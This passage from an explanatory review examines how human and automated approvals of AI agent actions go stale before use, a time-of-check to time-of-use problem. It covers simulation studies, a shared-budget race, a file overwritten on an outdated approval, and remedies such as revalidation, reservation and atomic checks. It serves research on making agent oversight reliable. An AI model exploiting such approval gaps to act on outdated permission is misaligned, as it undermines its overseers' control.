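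These extra risks add up. In the 2025 paper, which extends the approach to MDPs with irreversible mistakes, the agent reuses answers over shorter distances as $T$ grows, so the total risk from reuse vanishes. A fixed delay doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. For situations described by a single number, the bound allows on the order of $\sqrt T$ questions whose answers the agent must follow. Ignoring constants, if each late answer adds a risk of 0.0001, the total could be about 0.1 after a million steps and reach 1 after a hundred million. The proof would no longer show that the total risk approaches zero.

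The 2025 algorithm also sometimes queries the mentor after choosing its own action, and uses the answer only to improve later choices. Delay should do less harm here because the mentor's policy is fixed, so a late answer still correctly shows what the mentor does in that situation. Plaut and colleagues don't analyse this case of late learning data. An urgent answer that arrives too late to follow can also improve later choices if the agent stores it with the situation it was about.

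The guarantees would carry over most easily if the agent could wait safely without changing the situation, as the wait agent does in the corridor. Otherwise it has to act before the answer arrives, and it may have asked because it didn't know which actions were safe.

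## Approvals that expire before they are used

An approval can become wrong between the time a supervisor gives it and the time the agent acts on it. Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents did. A privileged program may check that a user is allowed to write to a file, then open the file a moment later. If the user replaces the file with a link to the password file in between, the program writes to the password file without having checked it. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem. Bishop and Dilger described it for file accesses in 1996. One classic remedy is to make the check and the use a single *atomic* operation, so that nothing else can happen between them.

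In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the idea to agents built on language models. These agents act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs. An agent might read a calendar with one call and book a meeting with the next, but the calendar can change while the agent interprets the first result. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed 66 office, banking and travel tasks by hand and found that this error could occur in 56 of them. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on the problem.

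Much of this security research is about attackers who change the state on purpose, but approvals also expire when the situation changes on its own while someone is deciding.

### Five simulated systems

Shraga and colleagues measured this kind of expiry in simulators of five self-adjusting systems. DeltaIoT is a network of wireless sensors, SimTune manages computing resources, mRUBiS is an online marketplace that repairs its own components, SWITCH chooses between object-detection models, and SimDex distributes jobs among servers. In each, whether an action is acceptable depends mainly on whether one measured quantity is within a limit. For example, the DeltaIoT network may lose at most 10 percent of its data packets.

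The researchers recorded runs of each system and had a fixed program, the checker, judge every proposed action twice. It first judged the action for the situation in which the controller proposed it, then judged the same action for the situation some steps later. Their main comparison uses a gap of eight steps, which is two seconds if a step lasts 0.25 seconds, but step length varies between simulators.

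They report two rates that are easy to confuse:

- *Verdict change* covers all proposed actions and includes changes in both directions. After eight steps, it ranged from 5.3 percent in SimDex to 48.4 percent in DeltaIoT.
- *Approval expiry* covers only actions that were acceptable at the first check and that the system let through. It is the share that had become unacceptable eight steps later, and it ranged from 3.4 to 24.7 percent.

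Suppose the checker initially accepts 80 of 100 actions. Eight steps later, 10 of those 80 have become unacceptable and 10 of the 20 rejected actions have become acceptable. Verdict change is then 20 percent (20 of 100 actions), but approval expiry is 12.5 percent (10 of 80 approvals).

One published rate can't be derived from the other. Over a long run, about as many verdicts change from acceptable to unacceptable as the reverse. If 48.4 percent of verdicts change, about 24 of every 100 actions would expire and another 24 would have been unacceptable at first. At most 76 would then have been acceptable at first, so the expiry rate would be at least 24 out of 76, or 32 percent. The reported rate for DeltaIoT is 24.0 percent, so the two rates evidently describe different sets of runs.

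A faster verdict would help in only some of these systems. In mRUBiS, 16.5 percent of verdicts had changed after one step and 32.7 percent after eight. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, about 48 percent had changed after one step and that share hardly moved afterward, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would make almost no difference.

### Distance to the limit, divided by recent change

To decide how long an approval stays usable, Shraga and colleagues take their bound for gradual dangers and replace the largest possible change per step with a recent average:

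$$\text{usable steps} = \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}.$$

After every step, the rule updates the average to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the size of the latest change. It also sets a minimum for the average and a maximum number of steps for which an approval can be used, so that an approval doesn't stay valid forever when the quantity happens to be still. If an approval is too old, the system takes a fallback action instead.

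Suppose DeltaIoT is losing 6 percent of its packets and the limit is 10 percent. If the loss has recently changed by 0.4 percentage points per step, an approval is usable for 10 steps, so the system can still use one that is 8 steps old. If the loss has changed by 0.8 points per step, an approval is usable for only 5 steps, so the same approval has expired and the system falls back.

The table shows the percentage of approvals that have expired after eight steps, for the full rule and for versions that use only one of its two parts.

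| System | No rule | Distance only | Recent change only | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| SimTune | 24.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| mRUBiS | 13.8 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| SWITCH | 6.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SimDex | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Using distance alone gives the lowest expiry rate, but a rule can achieve that by rejecting too many actions. A rule that rejected every action would let no expired approval through, but it would be useless. The expiry rates therefore mean little without a measure of how well the system still does its job.

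Shraga and colleagues report average reward only for DeltaIoT. It was −960 both without any rule and with the full rule, −1,050 with distance only, and −1,200 with a fixed deadline. The full rule thus removed the expired approvals without changing the average reward. Either expired approvals did little harm by this measure, or the fallback actions cancelled out the benefit of removing them.

The comparison with the fixed deadline isn't very informative, because every approval in this test was eight steps old, so a deadline could only accept or reject all of them. The score of −1,200 is presumably what the system gets if it always falls back.

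The rule is a heuristic with no guarantee, as Shraga and colleagues point out, because a quantity can change faster than its recent average. Suppose packet loss has been changing by 0.4 points per step and starts to change by 2. After the first such step, the average has risen only to 0.56. If the loss is then 4 points from the limit, the rule allows seven more steps, but the loss could reach the limit in two.

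The test conditions also favoured the rule, because it tracked the quantity that largely determined whether the checker approved an action. A person may approve an action for reasons that no single number captures.

In a separate test, four language models acted as judges in DeltaIoT. Depending on the model, between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include approvals that were wrong from the start, so they aren't expiry rates. Shraga and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule on approvals from a language model.

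### The last credit

Approvals can also expire because another agent uses up what they relied on. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Agent A asks to transfer 1 credit, and the request goes to a human reviewer. During the review, agent B transfers 1 credit from a different account, which is also within the limit. If the reviewer then approves A's request and the system acts on her approval, the team will have spent 11 credits.

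The reviewer made no mistake, since there was room for the transfer when the request reached her. Peng and Wu call this a *stale approval*. It is the slow form of *stale authorization*, in which a program makes the check and the gap between check and transfer may last only milliseconds. If A and B both check the budget at 9 credits and go ahead, the total is again 11. Ordinary database safeguards may miss the conflict because the two transfers change different accounts and conflict only through the shared budget.

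Shraga and colleagues' rule would fit poorly here. If nobody had spent anything for a while, the average recent change would be close to zero, so A's approval would seem safe for a long time, even though a single transfer is enough to make it wrong.

Peng and Wu tested the fast form with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. When each transfer relied on a budget figure read beforehand, about 80 went through. When the system coordinated each check with the transfer that followed, exactly 50 did.

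In a simulation, agents made purchases, some of which needed an approval that took one second. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an average of 2.6 out of 14.2 approvals per run no longer had a valid basis by the time of the purchase. With another tool, Omnigent, the average was 19.2 out of 20.8. The budget was deliberately scarce, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### One overwritten file

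Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced a stale approval in a working agent system with live language models. In one session, an agent read a protected file and asked for permission to change it. While the request was waiting, an agent in a second session got permission for its own change and saved a newer version of the file. The system then released the first approval. It checked the requester, the file, the type of operation and whether the permission was still in force, but not whether the file had changed, so the first agent overwrote the newer version.

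This error happened once, in the only run in which the system carried out an outdated approval. Zhang and colleagues had started eight runs, but three failed during setup and the other four didn't release such an approval. The result shows that the error can happen in this system, but not how often it does.

The proposed remedy records the file's version number in the approval and compares it with the current one before writing. In 300 constructed cases, this blocked all 160 writes that would have overwritten a newer version and allowed all 140 that were based on the current version. The test's design made this result nearly certain, because the test counts exactly the conflicts that the comparison detects.

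### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | the time of the observation behind the approval | changes before the deadline |
| State-dependent expiry | a measurable distance to a limit | sudden jumps and anything not measured |
| Revalidation | a quick check of the current state | changes between the check and the action |
| Reservation | something the system can set aside | changes in anything it did not set aside |
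| Atomic check and action | control over both the state and the action | effects outside that control |

**Fixed deadlines** are the simplest remedy, but no length suits every case. A short deadline rejects the approvals of careful reviewers, while a long one lets through approvals that another edit made wrong within seconds, as Zhang and colleagues note. A deadline is still useful as a last resort for forgotten requests, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of software for building agents, found that approvals in several products had no expiry of their own.

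**State-dependent expiry** adapts to how fast the situation is changing and doesn't require a second verdict. It works best for quantities that change gradually, such as packet loss or the distance to an approaching car. It helps little with a file or a contract, which changes all at once rather than drifting towards a limit.

**Revalidation** means checking the approval against the current state immediately before acting. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a web browser, where a page may change after the agent looks at it. Checking for relevant changes before each action blocked every manipulation the researchers demonstrated and added negligible running time.

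The check has to be automatic, since a second answer from the reviewer would arrive just as late. A program can compare version numbers or add up a budget, but it usually can't tell whether a change would have altered the reviewer's decision. Version checks therefore treat every change as relevant. Correcting a spelling mistake in a file voids an approval to edit another paragraph, even though the reviewer would give it again.

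A version check can also be too narrow. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company approves an invoice payment and then blocks the vendor. The invoice hasn't changed, so checking only the invoice would let the payment through. The paper's method allows each approval to authorize only one execution and ties it to other relevant facts as well as the invoice, but someone has to list those facts in advance.

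*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes revalidation at a company that uses coding agents to help make a design product. Each approval names one exact version of the code. Of the five proposed changes for which the company had settled on a version to test, three went on to a test release and two stopped before that. In one case, a new version of the code cancelled an earlier approval, and the system blocked reuse of the old test results. This is the company's own account of a handful of cases, with no comparison group.

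**Reservation** protects the approval instead of testing it afterwards. In the budget example, the system would set aside A's credit as soon as the request went to the reviewer and turn B away. If the reviewer refused A's request, the credit would become available again. Peng and Wu compared reservation with other methods in a simulation where reviews took one second and competing requests arrived during the wait. The last two columns show how much unrelated work the system finished in that second, with 8 and 64 separate team budgets.

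| Method | Approvals that lost their basis | Unrelated work done, 8 teams | Unrelated work done, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock for all work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Revalidation | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Competitors wait for the review | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Reservation | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

Revalidation never let the team overspend, but every approval was wasted because a competitor always acted first. In ordinary use, most approvals would presumably face no competitor. Reservation preserved every approval but was somewhat slower when there were many teams. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown mainly to their prototype's overhead.

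The main disadvantage of reservation, which the simulation doesn't include, is that it holds resources for requests the reviewer may refuse. This hardly matters when the hold lasts one second. If reviews took a day, a team could spend much of its time unable to use its own budget, so reservations need a deadline too.

Performing the check and the action as one atomic operation closes the gap that remains after revalidation. Zhang and colleagues stress that comparing version numbers isn't enough if another program can save the file between the comparison and the write. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has this gap.

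Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into one, which reduced the time between check and use from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds. If conflicting changes came at random once a minute on average, the chance of one falling in that gap would drop from about 2.8 percent to 0.12 percent. An attacker who could time the change might still succeed. Combining the calls also prevents the agent from looking at the first result before the second call begins, so it suits mechanical checks but not cases in which someone has to think about what the check found.

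The combined calls and two other measures together reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence only from 12 to 8 percent. The weak point was the program that looked for risky pairs of calls, which found 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 percent in the agent's plans.

Many actions can't be atomic. For example, a payment through another company's service can't be part of one's own database transaction. For such cases, Peng and Wu propose, but haven't yet built, a system that reserves the budget, records the intended payment, sends it with an identifier that prevents duplicates, and settles the reservation once the outcome is known. A delivery robot can't reserve a public road, so cars can still appear between its last check for traffic and the end of its crossing.

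The remedies work best together. A reviewer can judge whether a purchase makes sense, which a program may not be able to do, while the system reserves the money and checks at the last moment that the vendor isn't blocked. Shraga and colleagues suggest that every approval should record the situation and action it was about, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or revalidation, and a fallback. The system needs this information for a later check, and a simple "yes" doesn't include it.

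### How long people take to approve

Almost none of this evidence involves people. In the study by Shraga and colleagues, fixed programs and four small language models gave the approvals, and Peng and Wu represented the human reviewer with a one-second pause. People did give the approvals at the company that Pang and colleagues describe, but a handful of cases can't establish a rate.

Data from actual use suggest that people often take much longer than the simulated judges. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed recorded sessions with coding agents and found that the median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes. One wait in ten exceeded 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred exceeded 13.9 hours. With steps of 0.25 seconds, the median is 336 steps, compared with eight in the main test by Shraga and colleagues. However, a software project usually changes more slowly than a sensor network.

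These waits aren't approval times, because the next message may be a new task. *TraceLab* also measured how long tool calls in one product, Codex, spent on anything other than running the tool. The median was 0.13 seconds and the 99th percentile was 10 seconds. The paper suggests that approvals by people or programs may explain part of the longest delays, but the records don't separate approvals from other causes.

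*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes that coding agents proposed to make software faster. Accepted proposals took a median of 1.2 hours from submission to decision, and rejected ones took 24.3 hours. Some of the rejections were automatic, because one agent, Devin, closes its own proposals after a week without activity. The times also include any wait before someone looked at the proposal. If a reviewer opens a day-old proposal, checks it against the current code and accepts it a minute later, the approval is based on information that is only a minute old.

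No published study seems to report how often human approvals expire in a deployed agent product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure how long approvals take and record what an agent does during the delay after it hands over to a person. These measurements would show how old approvals are, but not whether they were still right when the agent acted. To find that out, a company would have to store the situation the reviewer saw and the one in which the agent acted, and have reviewers judge a sample of both.
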